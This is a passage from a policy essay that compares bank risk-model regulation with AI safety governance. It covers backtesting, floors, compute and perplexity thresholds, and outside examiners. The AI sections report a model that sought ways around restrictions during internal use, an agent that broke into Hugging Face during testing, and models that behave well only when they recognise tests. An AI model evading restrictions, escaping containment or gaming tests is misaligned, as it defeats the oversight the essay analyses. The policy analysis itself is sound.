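A bank that understates its trading risk by 12%, giving its model a 2% breach rate, has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for a year. Starting the yellow zone at four breaches would cut that to 26%, but an accurate model would then leave the green zone 24% of the time. More data helps with both errors. The bank that understates its risk has about an 8% chance of staying in the green zone in three separate years, compared with 71% for a bank with an accurate model.

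Because no cut-off avoids both errors, the 1996 rule shifts the burden of proof as the evidence gets stronger. In the yellow zone, the supervisor should raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is supposed to be automatic.

The test does nothing about banks that overstate their risk. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found that the six largest Canadian banks had two breaches in 7,354 trading days, when 74 were expected. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. Overstating risk is safer than understating it, but a bank that overstates it this much could make its model considerably worse before a backtest detected the change.

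### Choosing what to compare

A backtest also needs a clear definition of the outcome. Suppose a bank's value-at-risk is $100 million, and the positions it held overnight lose $110 million the next day, which is a breach. If the backtest also counts $20 million the bank earned in fees, the loss falls to $90 million and the backtest records no breach. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against results that included fees and the day's new trades, and that this could lead supervisors to accept faulty models.

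The Basel Committee now requires banks to count breaches twice, once using actual results and once using the results they would have had if their positions had not changed, and to use the higher count. A day for which the bank cannot produce a figure also counts as a breach. A trading desk with more than 12 breaches in a year has to use the standardised approach.

### When regulators set the rule aside

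Nearly all large banks had breaches in March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of the largest US banks had 57 breaches in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 each. An accurate model would average about 0.6 per quarter.

US regulators froze the multipliers at their end-of-2019 levels, and later excluded every breach between March 6 and March 27. Without the freeze, capital requirements would have been $3.3 billion higher. The regulators feared that banks would lend and trade less if their requirements rose just as they were making losses. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) announced similar relief in Britain, and the ECB (2020) temporarily lowered a separate multiplier that it sets.

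There was a good argument that the models were not to blame. Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve ran six standard models on a simple mix of shares and bonds. The best model had six breaches in the quarter and the worst had 11. The banks did about as well as the best model, even though their portfolios were much more complicated. But Abboud and colleagues also note that banks tend to set their value-at-risk cautiously, which would have reduced their breaches. The exclusion covered every bank, including any whose model was poor. Begley and colleagues had found that banks with little capital understate risk most when the whole system is under stress.

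The regulators still counted the breaches outside those three weeks, after deciding that most came from month-end adjustments or from risks particular to one bank. They had collected data from 25 banks to separate bad luck from bad models. They could also decide with some independence because they did not have to find the extra capital themselves.

### Why loans are harder to check

A bank gets 250 trading results a year, but its loans are all exposed to the same economy, so a year of defaults is closer to a single observation. Under the formula for capital requirements described earlier, if a large portfolio of corporate loans has a true probability of default (PD) of 1%, at least 2% of the borrowers will default in about one year in seven. A supervisor who punished the bank for such a year would often be punishing it for a recession rather than for a poor estimate of PD.

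The opposite error, accepting an estimate that is too low, is even more likely. Suppose the true probability of default is 2% and the bank reports 1%. The default rate will be 1% or lower in about 43% of years, and in those years the bank's estimate will appear accurate. A check using one year of loan data therefore fails to detect an estimate that is half the correct figure about as often as a check using one year of trading data fails to detect a value-at-risk that is 12% too low.

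Supervisors can average over more years, and the EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) compares banks' PDs with ten-year average default rates. In every asset class, PDs were on average higher than default rates, as they should be if banks include safety margins. The EBA also sorted banks into four groups by default rate. Average PDs generally rose with default rates, but the groups' PDs overlapped widely, and for corporate loans the two groups with the lowest default rates had similar PDs. The EBA concluded that differences in actual risk do not seem to explain all of the variation in PDs.

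This comparison is weaker than a backtest. The banks already had most of the ten years of default data when they set their probabilities of default (PDs), so a good match mainly shows that they used their own data, not that they can predict the next ten years.

Long averages are also slow to change. If a borrower group's default rate jumps from 1% to 2%, a ten-year average rises only to 1.1% after the first year. The EBA found that default rates on most kinds of retail lending had been rising since 2022, and that in some cases PDs had risen less. Part of that delay is intended, but the EBA warns that some banks' estimates may have become less cautious.

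### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A bank's estimate of the probability of default (PD) is hardest to check for loans that almost never default. If each of n independent borrowers defaults with probability p, the chance that none defaults is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the highest value that would still produce no defaults at least 5% of the time. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large. A bank that has watched 1,000 borrowers for a year without a default can say only that the PD is probably below 0.3%.

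Banks often report much lower figures. At the median bank using the foundation approach, the average PD for loans to governments is 0.02%. Supporting that figure with data would take 15,000 observations without a default, which is 75 years of records for all of the world's roughly 200 governments. The estimate therefore has to rest mostly on judgement, such as a rating agency's opinion.

*Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* recommends using the upper bound as the probability of default (PD). Its method also counts defaults in weaker grades when estimating the PD for the strongest grade, so a small group with no defaults does not get a very low PD. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, says many banks use upper bounds but often argue with their supervisors about the confidence level. For 1,000 borrowers without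 a default, the bound is 0.07% at 50% confidence and 0.46% at 99%. Tasche would avoid choosing a confidence level by treating every PD as equally likely before looking at the data, which gives about 0.1% in this example.

The same calculation shows that a clean record is weak evidence that the risk of an AI catastrophe is low. Companies have been publishing safety frameworks for about three years, and three years without a catastrophe would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability of up to 63%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk has been that high, but the record alone cannot rule it out. The three years are also not repeated trials of the same thing, because the models have changed so much.

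Users run a model far more often than its testers do. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 independent test runs, it could still do something dangerous in as many as 0.3% of runs. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 dangerous runs a day, even if real use exactly resembled the tests.

### Forecasting how a model will behave

A backtest for AI therefore needs outcomes that are less severe than a catastrophe and happen much more often. The closest existing example is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then counted how often the new model misbehaved, for example by deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The researchers used those rates as forecasts and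 compared them with the new model's behaviour in real use.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures the forecasts would be checked against, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not made entirely in advance.

The results were mixed. Across several models, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. But over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. In the worst case, it forecast that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search in 1.7 of every 100,000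 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame most of the large errors on differences between their simulation and the real product, which they think they can reduce.

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be less likely to distort this method's forecasts than the results of traditional tests. When the researchers asked a model whether each record came from a test or from real use, it labelled 99% or more of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5% of the simulated conversations, about the same share as for real conversations.

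Even so, this backtest covers ordinary misbehaviour. It provides little evidence about a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations, because a simulation of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it. It also measures what models tend to do for ordinary users, while a capability threshold concerns what a determined attacker could get a model to do.

### Failures in internal use

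Developers also learn about their errors by using new models themselves. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), from OpenAI, describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods, which OpenAI let some of its staff use under monitoring. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it instead of giving up as earlier models had, and it sometimes found one. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures.

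OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model further and began monitoring whole sessions, because a series of steps could be harmful even when each step looked acceptable. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity.

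OpenAI says that doing better on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. This is some evidence that the tests measure the right thing, but tests based on old failures are best at finding the same failures again. OpenAI also reports no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access, but doesn't say how many sessions there were. If there was no serious evasion in 300 independent sessions, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, while with 30,000 sessions it could be as high as 0.01%.

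### Incidents during testing

The break-in at Hugging Face was a more serious failure because it affected another company. CyberInsider reports that an agent accessed and modified material there, and counts it among recent incidents and evaluations that showed AI is getting better at cyberattacks.

Whether such an incident counts against a developer's measurements depends on what the developer had claimed. A break-in is consistent with a finding that a model is good at hacking, but it contradicts an assumption that the test environment would contain the model. It counts as a wrong forecast only if someone wrote that assumption down beforehand.

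According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. After the incident, it extended monitoring to all training and evaluation involving tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

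OpenAI chose this response itself, along with the two-week pause in some of its training. No rule set the consequences for an incident of that size. But one of its new procedures resembles the Basel rule for the yellow zone, in that a precaution applies unless someone can show it is unnecessary. If the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

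### What a developer would have to record

The automatic multiplier is the part of backtesting most worth copying. A supervisor can raise it without finding the flaw in the bank's model or showing that anyone intended to understate the risk. This would be even more useful for AI, because developers make too few findings for statistics to separate bias from honest mistakes. Either would lead to more caution next time.

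A developer has no capital requirement to multiply, but its test thresholds could include a safety margin. Suppose a developer must add safeguards when a model scores 80% on some test. If its forecasts have often been too low, the threshold could drop to 70% for its next model. As in the Basel rule, the size of the change should roughly match the past error. The margin would have to carry over from one model to the next, because a model may be obsolete by the time anyone has counted the forecast errors.

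The developer would first have to make claims that could turn out to be wrong.

| Subject | Claim recorded in advance | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | An upper limit that the score should exceed 10% of the time | An outside team gets a higher score |
| Abilities | The model cannot do a particular task | Someone gets the same version to do it within a year |
| Behaviour in use | The highest expected rate of each kind of misbehaviour | The real rate is higher |
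| Containment | The model will stay inside its test environment | It gets out |

The developer should not control the outcome used to check its forecast. A bank cannot decide how far the market falls, but a developer that forecast a low score could make the forecast come true by testing badly. The later score therefore has to come from another team, or at least from a second round of testing with better tools. Outsiders would also need help with the third row, since OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally cannot see data from real use.

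The rule also needs to discourage developers from forecasting too high. A bank that states a very high value-at-risk will have few breaches, but it has to hold more capital every day. A developer could always forecast "up to 100%" and never be wrong, so the rule could require it to prepare the safeguards for a threshold as soon as the upper limit of its forecast crosses that threshold, before the test takes place.

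Forecasts of test scores would give a supervisor more evidence than findings about thresholds. Suppose a developer makes 15 negative findings a year and claims that each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the supervisor allows two misses, a developer whose findings are actually wrong 15% of the time would still pass in 60% of years. If the developer instead made 100 score forecasts a year, each with a claimed 10% chance of failing, the supervisor could allow 15 misses. An accurate developer would exceed that limit in about 4% of years, and a developer whose forecasts failed 20% of the time would pass in 13%.

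Those figures assume that misses are independent, but often they would not be. One unexpectedly strong model could exceed dozens of forecasts at once, just as one market crash caused breaches at many banks. The supervisor should therefore count the separate causes, and someone other than the developer should decide when to excuse a cluster of misses.

Counting misses would also give developers a reason not to look for them. Basel's treatment of missing data suggests one remedy, counting a missing record as a miss. A failure the developer finds and reports could also count for less than one an outsider finds. Incident-reporting laws may reveal some of the most serious cases, but the smaller ones would matter more for the count.

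The steps in the penalty also need to be set carefully. Under the 1996 rule, the fifth breach adds 0.40 to the multiplier, each of the next five adds 0.10 or 0.15, and any after the tenth add nothing. Begley and colleagues found that breaches jumped just past the green zone, which suggests that banks responded to these steps. A developer's margin should start to rise with the first few misses beyond what chance would explain and keep rising in similar steps.

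A developer that accurately forecasts its models' test scores knows how they perform, but may still have put its threshold in the wrong place. A trading loss is the kind of harm that a bank's capital exists to absorb, whereas a test score is only a sign of what a model might help someone do. Checking a threshold against real outcomes is hardest for biological weapons, because ordinary use produces almost no relevant outcomes and nobody should cause them on purpose.

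## Floors and simple measures that do not rely on the firm's model

Backtesting works only if outcomes are frequent, and loan defaults and AI disasters are too rare. A regulator can instead limit how much a firm's own measurements matter. Basel III sets minimum values for some of a bank's estimates and for its total risk-weighted assets. It also adds a second capital ratio that ignores risk weights, and no longer accepts banks' own models for some risks.

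### Minimum values for estimates

Under the 2017 rules, a bank must use a probability of default (PD) of at least 0.05% for a loan to a company, up from 0.03%. For a loan with a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and 2.5 years to run, the higher minimum raises the lowest possible risk weight from 14.4% to 19.7%. LGDs also have minimums, such as 25% for an unsecured loan to a company and 5% for a mortgage. If a bank estimates an LGD of 10% for an unsecured corporate loan with a PD of 1%, it must use 25% instead, which raises the risk weight from 21% to 51%.

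These minimums remove the most extreme estimates, but they would have done little to correct the understatement in Germany. In the safest quarter of the loans that Behn and colleagues studied, PDs fell short of default rates by almost half a percentage point on average. The new minimum would have raised the lowest of those PDs by 0.02 points. Loans to governments are exempt from the PD minimum, although their PDs are based on the least data.

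A much higher minimum probability of default (PD) would bring back the problem with Basel I. If the minimum were 0.5%, a bank would need as much capital for a loan to a company with a true PD of 0.1% as for the same loan to a company five times as likely to default. Banks would again have a reason to avoid lending to the safer company.

### The output floor

The output floor applies to the total:

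Reported risk-weighted assets = the larger of the modelled figure and 0.725 × the standardised figure

If a bank's models produce €60 billion of risk-weighted assets and the standardised approach produces €100 billion, the 72.5% floor requires the bank to report €72.5 billion. Its 8% minimum rises from €4.8 billion of capital to €5.8 billion. If it has €6 billion of capital, all of it common equity, its ratio falls from 10% to 8.3%. Under the buffer rules, this reduces the most it can pay out from 60% of its earnings to nothing.

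When a bank's modelled figure is below the floor, its models no longer affect its capital requirement. Cutting the figure from €60 billion to €50 billion, or raising it to €70 billion, would not change the requirement. The bank therefore has no reason to understate its risks further, but it also has less reason to measure them well.

The floor still allows a lot of understatement. Suppose a bank reports €100 billion when accurate estimates would give €125 billion. If the standardised figure is also €125 billion, the floor is €90.6 billion, so the bank can keep reporting €100 billion. The floor will also be too low if the regulator's own risk weights are too low for some kind of loan.

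The floor applies to a bank's total, so the more capital one model saves, the less the others can save. Suppose the standardised figures are €90 billion for lending and €10 billion for trading, and the bank's credit models cut the lending figure to €62.5 billion. The total is then €72.5 billion, exactly at the floor, so a trading model that cut the €10 billion to €6 billion would save no capital. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, a Risk.net article, reports that large banks are considering whether to abandon their own models because of the floor.

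### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by total exposures, and the international minimum is 3%. The bank in the example needs about €6.2 billion of Tier 1 capital to meet the risk-based minimum and buffer on its €72.5 billion of risk-weighted assets. If its total exposures were €150 billion, the leverage ratio would require €4.5 billion, which is less than the bank already needs. If they were €250 billion, it would require €7.5 billion and become the tighter limit. In general, the leverage ratio is the tighter limit when a bank's average risk weight is below about 35%, leaving aside the extra buffers for the largest banks.

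The leverage ratio does not catch understated risk weights at banks with riskier loans. If a bank's average risk weight should be 60% and its models produce 40%, the leverage ratio does not bind, but an output floor of 43.5% (0.725 × 60%) does. In 2016, GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* had argued that the leverage ratio was a sufficient backstop because it would bind if a bank's models gave low weights to too many assets, and supervisors could already reject models they did not believe.

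### Where regulators gave up on models

Operational risk is the risk of losses from events such as fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. Basel II let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed to cover these losses in all but one year in a thousand. The largest losses are rare and differ greatly from one another, so a few years of a bank's records provide little evidence about losses that extreme. The Basel Committee withdrew the modelling option in 2017, after some banks' capital for these losses had proved too low.

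The replacement starts with a measure of the bank's income. The bank takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount from there to €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. It then multiplies the result by:

Loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ B)^0.8)

B is the result of the first step, and L is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years. If the income measure is €2 billion, B is €270 million. With average losses of €18 million a year, L is also €270 million, so the multiplier is 1 and the bank needs €270 million of capital. If average losses double, the multiplier rises to 1.24 and the bank needs €335 million.

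Countries may fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU and the UK have. This makes the requirement even simpler to check, but a bank that halves its fraud losses then gets no reduction in its requirement.

### Adoption by 2026

The EU is phasing in the output floor. It was 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and it is due to rise by five points a year to 70% in 2029 and then to 72.5% in 2030. On that schedule, the floor would first raise the example bank's €60 billion in 2028. In January 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version of the rules to January 2027, with the full floor due in 2030.

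The largest US banks already calculate their capital ratios with and without their own models, and must meet the minimum both ways. This works like a floor of 100% of the US standardised figure. On March 19, 2026, the federal banking agencies published three proposals, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). According to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026), banks with at least $700 billion of assets would move from the double calculation to a single one built on standardised methods. The United States would then need no floor under banks' models for lending, because those models would no longer count towards the ratios.

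A 2023 version failed after opposition from Congress, banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors. Only one governor voted against the new proposal, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). But the proposal set no date for compliance, which makes it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). The Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rule at the start of December.

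### How floors can backfire

A floor at some banks can make other banks' models worse. *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013) studies a theoretical banking system in which each bank knows more about risk models than its regulator does. In this system, a higher floor makes some banks lend less. In a later version of the paper, Colliard explains that the shortage of credit raises interest rates, which encourages other banks to adopt optimistic models and may increase total risk.

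Suppose a bank with €1 billion of capital can choose between a cautious model, which gives its loans a risk weight of 80%, and an optimistic one, which gives them 50%. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, it can lend €15.6 billion with the first and €25 billion with the second. If it earns 1% on each loan, the optimistic model brings in an extra €94 million a year. If competitors cut their lending and the bank's margin rises to 1.3%, the extra is €122 million. A bank that expected €100 million in penalties for using the optimistic model would therefore choose it only at the higher margin.

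In *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, Colliard (2015) considers a leverage ratio less effective than penalising banks that reported low risk weights and then suffered abnormal losses. The higher multiplier for failed backtests is a penalty of this kind for trading risk. Such a penalty targets banks that chose optimistic models, whereas a leverage ratio also raises costs for banks that hold safe assets and measure them honestly.

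Colliard accepts that such penalties need changes when the uncertainty is about rare losses. A bank that understates a once-in-a-generation risk can profit for years before the loss occurs, and the loss may then leave it unable to pay a penalty. This problem is worse in lending than in trading, and most of a bank's risk comes from lending, so loans still need floors even with penalties in place.

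The published version, *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2019), is more favorable to blunt rules. Supervisors can discourage optimistic models by auditing them, but audits are expensive, so it is best to make capital requirements somewhat less sensitive to risk. If safe loans have a risk weight of 30% and risky ones 90%, a bank that passes off a risky loan as safe cuts its weight by 60 percentage points. If the weights are 45% and 80%, the cut is 35 points, and the supervisor needs fewer audits to deter misreporting.

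Colliard also finds that a national supervisor may tolerate biased models when international rules set capital ratios different from those it would choose. This is one answer to GlobalCapital, which saw no reason to think the Basel Committee could judge models better than local supervisors. Even if the Committee knows less about a bank, a common floor limits how lenient its local supervisor can be.

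These theoretical results do not show how large the effects are. There is more direct evidence that banks stop modelling when it no longer pays. *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB*, a Risk.net commentary on the Basel Committee's new rules for trading risk, reports that one of the world's largest banks planned to drop its internal models for trading risk entirely. Two others expected every bank to move at least some trading desks to the standardised approach. Banks would have to spend money building and validating a model without knowing how much capital it would save.

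Whether this is a loss depends on how good the standardised approach is. The Risk.net commentary warns that the approach's weights rely on price movements from the 2008 crash. In early 2022, nine of 32 large banks found the COVID-19 period more stressful for their portfolios than 2008. A bank's own model can pick up such a change without waiting for regulators to revise a fixed table.

The approval tests for the remaining models can also favour riskier desks. Suppose a model is wrong by €1 million a day. On a desk that typically gains or loses €10 million, the error is 10%, but on a carefully hedged desk that gains or loses €1 million, it is 100%. The riskier desk is therefore more likely to keep its model.

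### Training compute as a floor for AI

An AI regulator could copy minimum values for estimates fairly directly by requiring every developer to make the cautious choice in a test, such as counting refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI did in its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra. The output floor is harder to copy because regulators have no standardised calculation of what a model can do. They would need a simple measure that triggers safeguards regardless of the developer's own test results. It should be easy to verify, hard to game and roughly tied to danger.

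Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to a leverage ratio, since it measures size without accounting for risk. If 10,000 chips each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they take about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about 290 days to reach California's 10^26. Outsiders without the developer's records can only estimate training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

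McCandlish also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that total includes training after the first stage. A commenter in the thread pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most." Even so, a threshold of 10^26 on its own would miss some very capable models.

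Since June, Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10^25. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, but the effect of lowering the threshold would be temporary. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, they would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years.

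Compute is hard to falsify, but developers can fairly easily use less of it. It is a weak floor and getting weaker because, according to McCandlish, much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does reflect better algorithms. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by the tokens that actually follow:

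Log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) ÷ N

Here q₁ is the probability the model gave to the first actual token, and so on for N tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives four actual tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8, so its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss".

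In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI models can do comes from learning to predict text. He proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no developer cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached an agreed milestone. He published OpenAI's own figures as a start.

Some METR staff welcomed the use of perplexity as a measure. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra calling it "a natural metric to track". A colleague, speaking personally, thought it was a much better metric than compute because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

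The main objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 that loss does not depend on this stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which pair OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for ability.

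| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a higher loss may be as capable or more so.

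A cap could also change how developers train. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and use the waiting time to find better training methods. A leverage ratio gives banks a similar incentive to swap safe assets for riskier ones.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov fitted a line to 19 downloadable reasoning models released over 18 months, predicting each model's capability score from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result also held for the leading developers, a cap could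 at most halve the speed of progress. The result might hold less well under an actual cap, because developers would put all their effort into whatever the cap did not cover.

Developers could also game perplexity. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some of the actual tokens a probability of zero. A subtler model could put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token that the developer's software filters out. This would lower every real token's probability by a tenth and raise log-perplexity by about 0.1 without changing the model's answers. For comparison, OpenAI's loss fell by slightly less than that between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99.

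An inspector who ran the model would catch that trick, but would probably struggle to catch a developer that had trained on less text similar to the test. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Anthropic uses different data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

An independent team could fix part of this problem. Ivanov adjusted for the different ways models divide text into tokens, and used only text written after the models' training data ended. Perplexities on web text, code and other material agreed so closely that the choice of material hardly changed the result. A regulator could do the same with secret test text if developers gave it access to versions of their models from before reinforcement learning.

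*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 100 two-option questions. The first gives the right answer 60% probability every time. The second gives it 99% on 80 questions and 40% on the other 20. The second model makes 20 mistakes and the first makes none, yet the second has the lower (better) log-perplexity, 0.19 against 0.51.

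Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger, but they bring back the difficulties a simple measure was supposed to avoid. For example, METR could give only a wide range for the acceleration in AI progress, even with Anthropic's confidential data.

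### Buffers for models used inside the company

All of these measures have to cover models that a developer has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often run such models with fewer safeguards and more access to company systems, while regulators get no warnings about them from users or the press. The California and New York laws cover internal use, but neither provides for independent verification.

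*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 proposal modelled on Basel III, would apply buffers to these internal models. Safeguards would tighten automatically as a developer's capabilities grew, based on three numbers: "Effective Compute-at-Risk", the total hours testers have spent attacking the model, and a score for how robust its alignment is. The proposal also includes a government clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities, because risk can build up across a sector without showing up in a review of any single model.

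Automatic steps are a good idea here, as they are in bank buffers, because nobody has to decide in a crisis whether to act. But the three numbers are not equally suited to triggering them. Hours of testing are easy to verify but also easy to inflate, since 1,000 hours of unskilled testing count the same as 1,000 hours by experts. Effective compute usually means compute adjusted for better algorithms, and only the developer has the data for that adjustment. An alignment score depends on the tests behind it, and a model that recognises them could lower the buffer by behaving well only while being tested.

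### Presuming that a threshold is crossed

A regulator could use a simple measure to assign the burden of proof instead of setting a fixed limit. The EU's AI Act already does this with compute, since the developer of a model above its threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. For capability thresholds, a regulator would treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless the developer can rule that out.

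This reverses the incentive to test badly. Suppose a model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold, and a model below it always fails the test. If weak elicitation means that a model above the threshold also fails 40% of the time, a failed test still leaves a 29% chance that the model is above it. If better elicitation cuts that failure rate to 5%, the chance falls to 4.8%. A developer that had to show that the chance was below 5% would need the better test, whereas under most current frameworks the weaker test could be enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

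Any of several simple measures could trigger the presumption, just as a bank has to satisfy both the output floor and the leverage ratio. If the limits had been 0.89 on loss and 140 on the capability score, GPT-4.5 would have triggered the presumption on loss, o1 and o3 would have triggered it on capability, and GPT-4o would not have triggered it. These limits were chosen with hindsight, and developers would adapt to them, but it is harder to avoid triggering two limits than one.

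Verifying the presumption takes work, because somebody has to judge whether the developer has ruled out the danger. If the developer judges its own evidence, little changes. Ruling out the danger may also become impossible as models pass the available tests, which was Anthropic's difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. Every leading model would then need the stronger safeguards, including some models that were harmless in the area concerned. That would resemble the withdrawal of banks' operational risk models, when regulators accepted a cruder requirement because they no longer trusted the finer measurement.

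## Outside examiners, access and penalties

If a regulator presumes that an AI model has crossed a threshold, someone other than the developer has to decide whether the developer has shown otherwise. In banking, examiners do this job. They work for the supervisor and have legal powers over the bank. AI developers have started to give outside reviewers access and to compare them with bank examiners, but the reviewers have far less power.

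### What a bank examiner can do

At the largest US banks, examiners work on site all year. They can demand any record and question any employee about it. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and deliberately obstructing an examination is a federal crime.

An examiner who finds a fault usually starts by telling the bank in writing to fix it. If the bank doesn't, the supervisor can negotiate a formal agreement, issue a public order, remove executives or impose fines, which can exceed $2 million a day for the worst violations. After JPMorgan's losses on credit derivatives in 2012, four regulators in the United States and Britain fined it a total of about $920 million, just under 1% of its annual revenue.

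When a rule is triggered by a bank's own measurements, the supervisor's most important powers are those that let it replace the bank's figure. It can reject a model, which puts the bank back on the standardised approach, or order the bank to raise its estimates. It can also set a higher minimum ratio for one bank. If a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the supervisor raises its minimum from 8% to 10%, the bank needs another €2 billion of capital, even if nobody has identified which estimate is wrong.

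Bank examiners see much secret information, and mostly keep their findings secret too. In July 2026, US regulators decided to send and store less of the most sensitive material and to review more of it at the bank (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). AI developers could use the same approach to protect details of how they train their models, which competitors would like to have.

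### Silicon Valley Bank

These powers help only if supervisors use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. That April, the Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review by its vice chair Michael Barr.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its model showed that this risk exceeded its limit. In April 2022 the bank changed the model to assume that customers would keep their deposits there longer. Cheap deposits that stay for years help offset the low income from old bonds, so the reported risk fell, but the bank had not reduced its actual risk. JPMorgan's traders had also ended a breach of a risk limit by changing a model.

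The Federal Reserve's examiners knew the bank had serious problems. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners criticised its modelling of interest-rate risk in November 2022 and planned to lower its rating, but the bank failed before they had done so. They had also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement on its risk management. Barr's review describes a culture in which staff felt they needed more and more evidence before criticising a bank.

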